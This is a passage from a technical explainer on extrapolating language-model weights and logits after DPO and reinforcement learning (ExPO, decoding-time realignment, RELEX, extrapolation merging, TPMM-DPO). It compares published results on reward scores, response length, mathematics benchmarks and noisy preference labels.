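This is the optimum for the smaller penalty β/(1+α). In the opening example with responses A, B and C, a step of α = 1 takes the β = 1 policy to the β = 0.5 policy, just as a second round with a moving reference would. But extrapolation leaves no chance to collect labels on C before the policy moves, so if C's estimated reward is wrong, the step increases the resulting error in the policy.

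A model that has had only a tenth of its training is still the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, but that reward differs from the one the labels imply. The extrapolation step multiplies the implicit reward by 1 + α, including its errors.

Extrapolating the weights gives the same policy only if log-probabilities change linearly with the weights, apart from the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for linearity. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, a straight line over training steps explained more than 70% of the variation for most weights and most token log-probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning was much less linear, at around 40% for the weights, so the result may not carry over to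 DPO.

They also show where linearity should break down. If a layer's weights and input both change linearly, its output has a term that grows with the square of the distance. That term was negligible during training, but at three times the distance it is nine times as large, while the linear part is only three times as large.

### Combining the two models at each token

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, work with the probabilities directly. At each token they run both models and combine their logits, $h_1$ from the trained model and $h_0$ from the reference:

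$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda h_1+(1-\lambda)h_0\big],\qquad \lambda=1+\alpha$$

Values of λ below 1 give a policy between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate.

This is still an approximation, because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once per response. Suppose that half of the reference's responses open with word A and half with word B. A tenth of the responses that open with A earn a reward of 2 and the rest earn 0, while every response that opens with B earns 1. The optimum gives the best responses a total probability of 17% at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.5. Extrapolating token by token from β = 1 to β = 0.5 gives them only 23%. It gives A too little probability because it ignores how much the extrapolation will improve what comes after A.

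Liu and colleagues compared the shortcut with retraining models at smaller values of β. On Reddit summaries with T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, the two methods gave similar win rates even for λ above 1, but as λ grew they agreed less on how often the policy ranks pairs correctly. In another task, a PaLM 2 model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding new ones. It did so at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

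Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each response. Combining their weights avoids this but scored worse on MT-Bench. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to reproduce the combined probabilities.

### Why the trained model was not the best point

When extrapolation improves a model, training had stopped short of the best point on that line. The simplest explanation is that β was too large. This fits the T5 summariser trained with reinforcement learning, since retraining it with a smaller β also raised its win rate. But when Liu and colleagues trained a summariser with DPO, the best λ was below 1, so training had already passed the best point. For Zephyr 7B, their best MT-Bench score was at about λ = 1. ExPO's best α for the same model was 0.1, the smallest value tried.

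Too little training doesn't fully explain ExPO's gains on the partial runs. Zheng and colleagues also trained on the same 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or for more epochs. Both changes raised the reward score, but neither matched ExPO on the default run, and extrapolation then added less. If every training step moved the weights equally far in one direction, the best extrapolated point from the 20% run would be only 70% of the way through full training. So the extrapolated 20% run probably did better because its weights had moved in a better direction, not because extrapolation took them further.

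Zheng and colleagues suspect that longer training picks up features such as length. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to random noise instead. Its method, RELEX, finds the main direction in which each weight matrix moved during the first part of reinforcement learning and extrapolates only along that direction. Discarding the rest of the movement improved the extrapolated models slightly. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line reduced their accuracy on the MATH benchmark from about 70% to 0.2%.

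### Better responses or longer ones

Length accounts for part of ExPO's gain. On held-out prompts, extrapolation lengthened the 20% run's responses from 294 tokens to 567. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 14 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 8. Response length after extrapolation was between 541 and 594 tokens for the 10%, 20% and 40% runs, which suggests that the search for α may partly have selected for the length that the reward model scored highest.

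Longer responses alone are unlikely to explain ExPO's reward gains, based on a control with length-biased training data. After 20% of the training steps, a model trained on this data averaged 748 tokens per response. ExPO increased that to 875 tokens but raised the reward score only from 5.05 to 5.11, whereas it raised the score of the model trained on random data from 4.37 to 6.08. After 40% of the steps on biased data, even α = 0.1 brought no improvement. ExPO may have had little besides length to amplify in these models.

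Choosing α also uses 1,000 prompts that the ordinary DPO models never see. To check whether this gave ExPO an unfair advantage, Zheng and colleagues trained those models further on the same prompts with their preference labels. The extra training raised the 20% run's score by 0.09, while ExPO raised it by 1.71. ExPO still has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses a separate reward model to pick α.

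Results on tests with fixed answers were mixed for the twelve released models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose for all twelve, while general knowledge scores on MMLU hardly moved. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, six models improved and six got worse. In one of the largest gains, a Zephyr model went from 11.4% to 27.3% with an α of only 0.1. But when Liu and colleagues retrained the same model with a *larger* β, which kept it closer to the reference, its score also rose, from 12.7% to 30.0%. Because a small step away from the reference and a move towards it both more than doubled the score, the gains probably come more from a change in something like the format of the answers than from better mathematical ability.

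### Tests on mathematics from 2026

Automatic checks of correctness avoid a judge's bias toward long answers. Wei and colleagues used ExPO as a baseline on three Qwen models, extrapolating from the first 15% or 20% of a reinforcement learning run. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | ExPO | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
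| Qwen3-4B | 26.2 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 41.7 | 46.2 | 47.1 |

ExPO achieved between 67% and 87% of the improvement from full training, whereas it had matched full training with DPO. The comparison omits the partly trained models' scores, so it is unclear how much of ExPO's improvement came from the extrapolation.

Wang and colleagues also found that performance rose and then fell as they extrapolated the weights further. Extrapolating from the first 300 training steps worked best at about step 900, or α = 2. Extrapolating the logits scored 44.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 41.9% for continued training. Weight extrapolation worked best when they alternated it with real training. With 20 training steps before every 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 training steps, while ordinary training took 1,100. Each short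 stretch of training draws new samples and corrects the direction before the next extrapolation.

### Which two models define the line

ExPO works when the second model is a further-trained version of the first. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from extrapolating between two separately trained chat models, even when both came from the same base, and extrapolating between models from different bases easily caused collapse. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a similar failure with two models that generate driving scenarios, one favoring realistic scenarios and the other dangerous ones. Extrapolating past either model along the line between them quickly made the output unstable. Adding multiples of a weight change learned for one preference was much steadier.

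Several such changes can also be combined. *PEO* (2025) extrapolates after DPO training for helpfulness and harmlessness. It tested weights of up to 2.0 for each direction and settled on 0.75 and 0.50 for both the original Llama 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The evidence conflicts on whether extrapolation can start from a base model with no fine-tuning. In Zheng and colleagues' test, extrapolating from Mistral 7B's base model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward score. But Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation Merging* that the same kind of step usually raised benchmark scores. They measured knowledge, mathematics and coding instead of human preference, which may explain the difference.

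### Averaging weights

Averaging moves in the opposite direction, to a point between models. If two models share a useful change and each has some noise of its own, averaging keeps the useful change and shrinks the noise, while extrapolating enlarges both. *Extrapolation Merging* combines averaging with extrapolation. Lin, Xu and colleagues extrapolated the two best checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning away from the base model, then averaged the results. The table shows average benchmark scores.

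| Model | Best checkpoint | Averaging only | Extrapolation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.1 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 48.6 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 49.1 |

Extrapolation contributed most of the gain for the two Qwen models, but these gains are narrow. An 18-point rise on GSM8K accounts for all of Qwen2-7B's improvement, and its score on a Chinese knowledge test, which fine-tuning had already lowered, fell further. Lin, Xu and colleagues also chose the checkpoints, α values and averaging weights using the same benchmarks they report, so gains as small as Mistral Nemo's could come from selection alone.

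*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses a weighted average of all the policies so far as the next reference, not as a final model. Ordinary iterative DPO uses the latest policy as the next reference. TPMM-DPO learns the averaging weights from the preference labels, with a bonus for spreading them over several policies.

Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data and randomly reversed some of the labels. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

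| Labels reversed | Both methods, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO's win rate peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then declined, while TPMM-DPO's kept improving. A plain average of the past policies also prevented the decline but reached only 63.7%. The learned weights beat the plain average only with the right bonus. Without it, they concentrated on a single policy and the win rate was 63.0%. Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to slower accumulation of label errors. This probably explains only part of it, because TPMM-DPO still led by about 7 points when they reversed no labels.
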